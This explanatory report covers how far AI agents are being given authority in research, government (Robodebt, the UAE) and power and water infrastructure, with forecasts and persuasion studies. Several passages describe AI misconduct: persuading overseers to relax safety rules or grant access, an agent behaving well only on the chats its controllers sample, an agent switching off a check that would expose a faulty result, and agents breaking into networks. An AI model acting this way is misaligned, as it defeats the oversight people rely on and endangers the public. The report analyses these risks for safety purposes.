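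Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed firms for *The state of AI in 2026* and found that 40% of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Factories also installed electric power well before it paid off, but the same pattern would appear if the agents were not very useful. McKinsey's figures do not show how much authority the agents have.

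Delegation to AI has moved much faster inside Anthropic. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work at only one company, and people still supervise that work. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product and used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact number may be inaccurate. Even half that share would be a large increase in six months.

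These figures measure different things, but together they fit the theory fairly well. An AI company has staff who understand the tool, can undo most mistakes and do not need a regulator's permission to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect delegation to be fastest there and slower in banks and government offices. A similar jump in work where errors are serious and hard to reverse would count against their theory, and they name the speed of adoption in such work as a key measure.

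Anthropic's figure also matters because, if AI systems can do AI research, they may improve the next generation of systems, which could then do more of the research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. To test how close it is, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the original authors then graded the agents' papers.

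The original authors rejected both papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's summary, reports that the agents proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after testing them on poor data. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, used less than half of their budget for running models, and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The team admits that two papers are a small sample and that the graders knew an AI system had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who led the study with others, are known for doubting rapid self-improvement, so they recruited collaborators who did not all share their views.

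This result is compatible with Anthropic's. Much AI research consists of tasks whose success is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and agents have become good at those. The team points out that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI made 26% of the work a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, research would go only about 35% faster. At 90% of the work, it would go about nine times faster. Most of the possible speed-up therefore depends on the last and most open-ended part, where the tested agents did badly.

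### How the argument has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They were answering Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. Alexander considered self-improvement central and was surprised that they hardly mentioned it. They replied that a system cannot overcome external obstacles, such as laws or a lack of real-world data, by improving its own design. They added that controlling AI without first solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

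A year later Narayanan was slightly less categorical. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine learning researchers in July, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still did not think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. His interview with Persuasion is also about why the transformation will take decades rather than months.

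By October the emphasis had moved from predicting human control to arguing for it. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) write that full automation is only one of the directions in which AI could develop. They want researchers to build agents that reveal their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that people can work with them instead of just receiving a result. They think too much research aims at complete automation, partly because of economic incentives.

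This makes the earlier prediction about market forces look less secure. If buyers reliably preferred AI that people could control, developers would need little encouragement to build it. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses now favour collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, but they call this a minority position. They have not reversed their view, since the 2025 essay was always advice as well as prediction. But the outcome now seems to depend more on what people choose to build.

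Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly commentary on AI, doubts that deciding not to hand the future to AI will be enough to prevent it. In *AI #197* he notes that many people oppose a handover but also recognise that strong forces would push towards one once someone had built a superintelligent system.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

The disagreement about speed helps explain why careful forecasters give such different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If AGI did arrive by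 then, the median year was 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, starts from a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI systems would progress from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in roughly two and a half years. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz thought in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, though he added that they might not.

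The doubling time alone cannot explain the gap. Even if it were seven months, the same system would reach year-long tasks in about four years, long before 2050. The larger disagreement is over whether progress on measurable tasks will carry over to every occupation. Succeeding half the time is far from reliable, and much of what a nurse manager or a grid operator knows is not written down. The last occupations could take decades to automate if AI has to learn such work separately in each industry, as self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, but they could be automated quickly if automated research finds a general way around this.

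Both sides have some evidence against them. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures wrote a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, its technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as he has acknowledged. That record supports treating capability and diffusion as separate questions. Even if a system met FRI's definition next year, a bank would still have to connect it to the payment system, and a regulator would have to allow it.

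## AI in government decisions, from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through government offices, but at least one government has set a two-year deadline for handing half of its work to AI agents. Officials could adopt recommendations they cannot check, and states could come to depend on AI instead of on their citizens. AI systems could also persuade the voters and officials who are supposed to control them. Some researchers worry more that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power.

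### Australia's automated debts

Simple software has already done great harm in public administration. From 2015 the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the Australian financial regulator APRA.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 income over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, even though she truthfully reported no income. The software then calculates that she owes the government money.

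An official with a recipient's payslips could have spotted a mistaken debt in minutes. But the public inquiry into the Robodebt scheme found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated debts and notified people, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some recipients could not answer the scheme's letters because of disability or distress.

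The government raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against roughly 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. It pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. These estimates come from *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. (The Australian government later spoke of more than 500,000 victims.)

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, but the government continued. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts it had based wholly or partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts.

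In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had tried to collect. It also reports that some victims went without food and some died by suicide.

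If an official had spent an hour reviewing each of the 433,000 cases, at A$50 an hour, the review would have cost about A$22 million, less than 1% of what the scheme eventually cost. But review would have helped only if officials had been free to reject averaging. Officials ordered to accept the method would have approved the same debts.

Robodebt did not use AI. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the inquiry described "a system of business rules" that would keep running unchanged until people rewrote them. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show that a debt was wrong. If an AI model combined hundreds of details about a person to judge whether she had been honest, neither she nor the official handling her case could easily redo the calculation. The official might accept the model's recommendation because he had no grounds for rejecting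 it.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that agentic AI would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

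The plan was still on course in late November, when the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Seventeen national and international partners have joined, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). From March 2027, people should also be able to ask for government services in their own words through an assistant called Mira.

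So far the agents have much less authority than the announcement suggests. The government launched the first four federal agents in May. They support procurement teams, help verify tax data, find information for customer service staff and help technicians fix computer systems. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) mostly describes them as helping employees, not replacing them.

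Individual emirates, which have their own governments, have more autonomous services. Abu Dhabi's public services app automatically renews certain licences, and an agent in Ajman can guide businesses through renewing their trade licences. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days. But 13 of those 16 rely on the same payment reconciliation system, according to WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). A government could therefore report that agents run half of its services even if people still make nearly all the difficult decisions.

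Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, says in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. He says that both people and AI systems audit the logs. The government considers about 30% of services too risky for agents. Al Olama calls any decision that affects a person's livelihood a "red line", and says that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for the harm it does.

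These safeguards would rule out a scheme like Robodebt if officials applied them strictly, but it is hard to decide which services should be off limits to agents. Renewing a trade licence is usually routine, but a shopkeeper may have to close if an agent wrongly refuses. If only 70% of services qualify for agents, the government has to automate about five in every seven of those to reach half of all services. A minister assessed on speed therefore has a reason to classify a borderline service as low-risk.

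The logs could reveal mistakes, but someone has to act on them. Australian ministers heard about Robodebt's mistakes for years from victims, public servants and lawyers, and dismissed or ignored them, according to Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. (That account comes from the party that replaced them in office.)

The UAE also plans to train more than 80,000 federal employees to use agents. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, will help, according to Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*. The training could help employees notice when an agent is wrong, but it will do less to preserve their ability to work without agents unless the courses also cover that.

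### Why states have served their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people in order to function, so even an agent that makes no mistakes could weaken citizens' influence by doing work that the state once needed them to do.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with states' historical need for their citizens, who paid taxes, worked in the economy and the administration, and fought in the army. States had reason to build schools to get skilled workers, and to extend political rights to motivate soldiers. The researchers believe that such needs helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders or let others overthrow him.

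AI could reduce each of these needs. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, governments could tax the profits instead of wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to use without its help. Governments would have reasons to accept these changes, including lower costs and rivalry with other states. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if the government could control them, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

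A strike puts less financial pressure on a government that relies less on taxing workers, even if the legal right to strike stays the same. If taxes on workers supply 80% of a government's revenue, a strike that halves their earnings costs the government about 40% of its income. If those taxes supply only 10%, the same strike costs it 5%, and the government could more easily wait for it to end.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them. In the worst case, the state would pursue its own survival and treat citizens as an inconvenience.

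The weakest part of this argument is its account of why governments look after people. Pensioners in democracies pay less tax than workers and do not serve in the army, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. Voting rights can therefore protect people whose labour the state does not need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that workers support pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old, and that no such group would remain to defend the others if nobody's work mattered. This reply is hard to test because no country has been in that position.

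### The comparison with oil states

The nearest real example is the "rentier state", which lives on income from outside sources such as oil sales. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such states depend less on their citizens and so can ignore them more easily. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Profits from AI could have the same effect.

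Political scientists disagree about how well this describes oil states. In 2001 Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. But countries with oil may differ from others in ways that such a comparison misses. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and did not find that they became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

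Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. Countries with strong courts and elections may therefore be able to keep them after a sudden fortune. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs their labour, so it doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state no longer needs its people.

The comparison with oil states may understate the danger, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, whereas AI could replace them as well as the taxpayers. The comparison may also mislead, because oil lies under a particular country, while AI profits may go to companies abroad. Many governments could lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI. They would not become independent of their citizens as a rich oil state can, but they might become dependent on foreign suppliers.

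The UAE already has large oil revenues, and voters there cannot replace the government. Its use of AI agents will therefore provide little evidence about whether AI makes a democracy less responsive to its citizens. A better test would be whether an established democracy became less willing to protect workers' interests as its tax revenue from wages fell.

### Persuading voters and officials

AI systems could also influence government by changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

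In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000.

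| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

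The AI systems' advantage came mostly from speed and volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI system write at a human length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

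The fourth experiment tested whether people would act, by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI system and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group of participants was detectably more willing to give.

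These experiments are strong, but they tested paid volunteers who talked to a stranger about politics, and officials work under different conditions. A minister can ask colleagues for a second opinion and may know the subject well. But she might consult the same AI adviser every day, which could matter more than one conversation, and she could not check everything it wrote. If each claim took five minutes to verify, 37 claims would take about three hours and 12 would take one hour. A ministry could therefore limit the length of AI briefings and the number of claims in them, although nobody has tested whether this would protect officials.

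Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, consider what would happen if an AI system persuaded the people responsible for controlling it to, for example, relax a safety rule, grant it wider access or ignore a warning. They point out that plans for controlling AI often treat human oversight as reliable, even though an AI system could try to manipulate the overseers.

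Levy and colleagues' detailed scenarios take place inside AI companies, but the same problem could arise in government. An official who decides whether an agent may approve benefits might ask that agent, or another copy of the same model, to assess the risks. The eight experts surveyed for the paper disagreed widely about which scenarios were most dangerous, largely because they had different views on how well persuasion would work. Levy and colleagues expect today's models to have very little tendency to manipulate people unprompted. The paper is better evidence that models should be tested for this kind of manipulation than that they are already manipulating officials.

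### Obedient AI in the hands of a few

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that rich companies, campaigns and states could use persuasive AI to gain more influence, and that its suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. A group with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer people. Aligning the AI perfectly with its users' wishes would not remove this risk, because the risk comes from the AI's obedience to them.

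The fear of a coup carried out with AI can call for the opposite remedy to the fear of misaligned AI. Suppose AI agents run a finance ministry's payments, and a president who has lost an election orders them to stop paying the courts. Someone who mainly fears misalignment wants agents to follow their operators' instructions reliably, while someone who mainly fears a coup wants them to refuse this order. But agents that can refuse illegal orders can also refuse legal ones by mistake, preventing an elected government from carrying out its policies.

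The two worries also conflict over who should have the most capable systems. Limiting these systems to a few closely watched companies could give those companies the means to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this policy for other reasons.

Some measures help guard against both misaligned agents and a president who gives agents unlawful orders. A government can require two separate institutions to authorise an unusual payment, and send the agents' logs to auditors whom the president cannot dismiss. Developers can also train an agent to refuse unlawful orders without resisting shutdown. People could then still stop a misaligned agent, but a president could also switch off an agent that refused and install one that obeyed. Someone other than the president would therefore need a say in which systems the government may install.

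### When courts and elections would not be enough

Courts, elections and public inquiries have corrected automated systems before, without anyone having to solve AI alignment. In Australia, a court found Robodebt unlawful, and a party that had promised an inquiry won the 2022 election. The government then accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle, and said it would consider new laws and an audit body for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

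The correction worked partly because victims knew about the harm, since anyone who receives a letter demanding A$4,000 will notice it. The inquiry recommended telling people when they are subject to automated decisions and how to dispute them. This helps people who receive a decision, but if an AI agent never tells someone about a benefit, or ranks their complaint too low for anyone to read, they may not know there is anything to challenge.

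Robodebt also applied one faulty method to everyone, so a court could reject the method itself. An AI system may make different mistakes in different cases. If it handles a million claims and wrongly refuses 1% of them, it harms 10,000 people. If 5% of them appeal, tribunals see 500 cases that may look like unrelated errors. The tribunals could correct all 500 and still leave the other 9,500 people without their money. To find the pattern, someone would have to check a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones.

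Judges also need a way to assess the evidence independently. If a court relied on the same model as the ministry to summarise a case, it might repeat the ministry's mistake. Similarly, a civil service rule that requires an official's signature fails when the official has neither the time nor the knowledge to disagree.

Finally, a government has to be able and willing to obey the ruling. Australia could stop using averaged income and still pay benefits. A ministry that no longer had the staff to assess claims without AI agents might have to choose between running an unlawful system and stopping payments, and a judge might hesitate to force that choice. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation might ignore the court. The first failure could happen in any country that automates carelessly, while the second would require a much deeper political change.

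## AI in power, water and communications infrastructure, from 2025

Power grid operators may have only seconds to correct a mistake, whereas a tribunal can correct a wrong benefits decision months later. AI systems could gain influence over power, water and communications networks if companies build AI into daily operations or if AI agents break in from outside. Companies already use AI in operations, mostly for forecasts and advice, and simulated attacks suggest that agents are getting better at breaking in.

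### How operators keep a grid in balance

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. On North American grids, large generators spin in step and make the current alternate 60 times a second. When customers use more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and this frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse.

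People and machines divide the work of running a power grid according to how fast each task has to happen. Operators forecast demand a day or more ahead and schedule enough power stations to meet it. Every few minutes, dispatch software works out the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any line, and sends each station an output target. Controllers on the generators correct small changes in frequency within seconds. Protection relays follow fixed rules to disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, because no person could react in time.

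The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, balances about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, puts peak demand during the storm of February 2021 at 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 in a typical winter and 67 in an extreme one. Many power stations also failed in the cold, and operators cut off millions of customers to save the rest of the grid. On a day like that, a forecast 3% too low would leave a gap of about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

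### Where grid operators use AI

| Task | Time available | Use of AI | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand | Hours to days | Daily use at some operators | Operators |
| Maintenance | Days to weeks | Models predict which equipment will fail | Engineers |
| Sorting alarms | Seconds to minutes | Researchers offer language-model tools | Operators |
| Dispatch | Minutes | At least one national operator plans to add it | Software that operators supervise |
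| Protection | Fractions of a second | Little | Fixed-rule relays |

The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec uses AI every day to forecast short-term demand, Verdict reports. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, listed two machine-learning tools already in use in 2025. One forecasts battery charge levels and the demand of very large, flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. ERCOT sees promise in language models as supporting tools, but notes that they have little training data about power systems and that their output is not reliably consistent with the laws of physics.

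Even ordinary weather can set off a flood of alarms in a control room. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, offers a language-model tool that ranks alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory. The Ohio operators in 2003 had stopped receiving alarms, and neither tool would have helped them unless it had also been designed to detect that failure.

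California's grid operator uses several cooperating AI agents to help manage outages, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a paper by OATI, which sells such software. The paper stresses that human operators keep the final authority. Britain's system operator, NESO, and Alphabet's Tapestry project are planning a "Grand Optimiser" for dispatch. *AI In Grid Operations*, by the consultancy Verdantix, finds that utilities are quickly adopting AI for forecasting and planning but seldom use it for autonomous control in real time.

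Human operators' final authority gives them less control over power dispatch than over planning. Dispatch software that runs every five minutes issues 288 sets of instructions a day, each covering hundreds of power stations. Operators who spent one minute on each set would need almost five hours a day and could still check very little. In practice, they supervise the software by watching for signs of trouble, and they would probably supervise an AI version the same way.

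### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice covers the computers that control physical equipment such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers.

According to CISA and its partners, companies typically use predictive models close to the machinery, for example to spot a failing pump, and language models in the office, often on data exported from the plant. The division is not strict, since some modern local controllers run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. They also warn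 that automated decisions can make a plant's actions depend more closely on one another, which raises the risk of a cascading failure.

The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to ensure that every AI-enabled process can revert to ordinary automation or manual work. They also recommend setting performance thresholds in advance, below which a plant stops using a model. This advice is voluntary, so while it is good evidence of what experts consider safe, it does not show what companies do.

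They also tell operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, of which ten will fail in the next month. A model that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy pumps will produce nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Engineers who inspect every flagged pump will find nothing wrong about five times in six, and may start to ignore the warnings.

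### Tracing a loss of control through the loop

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method for finding hazards. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even if no component breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to systems that contain AI.

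STPA describes a system as a loop in which a controller, such as a person in a control room, uses a mental picture of a process to choose an action. The action changes the process, and sensors return feedback that updates the picture. An action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it is not needed, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

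The paper's worked example is a hypothetical AI agent that reads suspects' chats for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb plots. The loss to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified plot. The controllers are the people who oversee the agent, and the process is chat monitoring. The controllers can update the agent, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service. For feedback, they read samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with information from other sources.

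The controllers could therefore go wrong by leaving a faulty agent in service, updating a working one and causing new errors, removing a faulty one too late, or putting it back too soon.

The analysis then considers why they might do so. In one scenario, the agent learns patterns that predict plots better than the controllers' search terms, and starts to rely on them instead. The controllers find unflagged chats that contain their terms, conclude that the agent is failing, and correct it. The agent now misses more plots because the controllers had an outdated picture of how the agent worked, even though nothing in the loop was broken. In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the controllers will sample, and behaves well only on those.

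Even honest sampling is a weak check for rare events. If there are five real plots among 100,000 unflagged chats and the controllers read 500 chats at random, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them.

Barrett and colleagues leave out systems controlled by an AI, so their analysis does not cover a fully automated plant. But the same loop is useful for analysing a water plant where an AI agent sets the chlorine dose and a supervisor can switch to manual control. If dirt makes the chlorine sensor read too high, the agent will lower the dose. The supervisor's screen, which uses the same sensor, will show a normal level while the water becomes unsafe. She would find the fault only if someone tested a sample by hand.

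CISA similarly recommends that staff learn to check AI outputs against other instruments and their own senses. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a more general rule, that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The paper is about scientific computing, where an agent told to get a simulation to finish might switch off the check that would reveal a faulty result. An agent that controlled a water plant's chlorine levels and also wrote the plant's safety report would create the same problem.

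How well a human supervisor can protect people from an AI's error depends on how much time she has. If treated water spends eight hours in a tank before it reaches customers, she has most of that time to find the error. A grid operator might have less than a minute. Human oversight can therefore work well in one kind of infrastructure and fail in another, even if the companies use the same AI and train their staff equally well.

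In one of the paper's scenarios, the controllers know that they should take an AI system offline but leave it running because an essential service has come to depend on it. Of the paper's scenarios, this is the closest to lasting influence. It can happen without a technical fault, and better sensors would not prevent it.

### Breaking in from outside

An AI agent can affect infrastructure without a company's permission if it can break into the company's computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. AI agents completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and 6 of 10 in May.

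If every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attack, an agent that completes a 32-step attack 30% of the time succeeds at about 96% of individual steps. To complete it 60% of the time, the agent needs to succeed at about 98%. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the success rate of a long attack. But ten attempts are a small sample, so the results are stronger evidence that agents could complete the attack than that they improved. If the true success rate had been 45% in both months, the two results would still have differed by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

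A simulation leaves out much of what could stop an attack on a real company, especially security staff who notice and respond. If they had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each step, only about 19% of otherwise successful attacks would get through all 32 steps. A 60% success rate in the simulation would fall to about 12%. But whoever runs the agent can copy it. With a 12% chance of success against each of ten companies, the copies would break into at least one about 70% of the time.

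Controlling a power station takes much more than taking over a network. An intruder would also have to reach the plant's separate control system and understand its equipment, and the owner could disconnect machines or run them by hand. AISI's result is therefore evidence of how easily agents might gain access, but weak evidence of how long they could keep it. The agents in AISI's test had also been told to attack, whereas in the later incidents of 2026, agents broke into real systems without such an instruction.

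AI agents could endanger infrastructure even without goals of their own, because a criminal or a hostile government could use them. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a notice from the US water industry's security organisation, warns that attackers increasingly target the control systems of critical infrastructure.

### What protects a plant, and what weakens the protection

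Old equipment slows both routes. Many plants rely on machines that do not produce data in a standard format, so an AI system cannot easily read or command them. Certification is another obstacle. According to CISA, AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure, and international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing. A company that wants AI to control a safety system may therefore have no clear test to pass. But an advisory tool may face fewer requirements, and operators could come to follow its advice almost every time.

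Physical separation keeps a plant's control system off the internet and away from the company's office network. The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. An AI system that can't send commands can't open a valve itself, whatever its goals, but separation makes no difference if a person opens the valve on its recommendation. Separation is therefore much better at preventing unauthorised access than at keeping people from depending on the system's advice.

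Remote connections weaken the separation. Some equipment now comes with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and an owner may not know about every connection a supplier has added. The agencies therefore want owners to ask whether a product can run entirely on site and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features.

Plants with no direct connection can fail together if they rely on the same cloud provider. On 20 October 2026 a power fault at one Google data centre in London affected 38 services and disrupted banking apps, court video systems and deliveries, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Customers of the financial company Revolut could not pay by card across Europe. If several grid operators ran their forecasting models in one data centre, they could lose them all at once. A blackout could also cut an operator off from a cloud model it needed to restart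 its grid.

Manual fallback is the most important safeguard against lasting influence, because it lets people do without the AI system entirely. Its decline is also the hardest to notice. CISA and its partners warn that plant staff may lose their manual skills, as a bank's cash managers could. If 10% of a plant's operators leave each year, only about 35% of those who ran it before AI will remain after ten years. The plant's emergency manual could still describe manual control accurately even if most of the staff have never tried it. Regular practice can prevent this, but it costs money and brings no visible benefit in a year when nothing fails.

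### The outages of November 2026

Several large systems failed within a week in November 2026, and many people suspected hackers or rogue AI agents. On 12 November Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world for almost a day. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* reports that more than 80% of the servers that handle incoming connections had stopped responding because of a bug introduced in July. Microsoft also blamed heavier traffic and reduced server capacity.

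The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped take-offs nationwide for about four hours. CityNews attributes this to a routine router replacement that overloaded the system. Communications failed at 17 of 22 major control centres, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. Gulf News reports about 9,200 cancelled flights that day, while Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports 12,500. Some radio and radar still worked, so controllers could guide planes already in the air and keep the rest on the ground. Power grid operators have no equivalent to stopping take-offs, because switching off the grid is the harm they are trying to prevent.

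On 16 November a bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some that involved other banks. Apple and the National Security Agency had outages the following day. Officials denied that a cyberattack had caused these failures and played down the idea that AI agents had, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

T. J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the newspaper that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suggested a shared cause, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common agent very unlikely but said nobody could rule it out.

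The probability of six outages in a week depends on what counts as an outage. If serious outages happen independently and average one a week, a week with six or more should occur about once in 32 years. If they average two a week, such a week should occur almost once a year. After the FAA failure, journalists also reported smaller problems, such as a weather service website that was down for about an hour. Counting such problems in a bad week but not in ordinary weeks makes the bad week look more unusual than it was.

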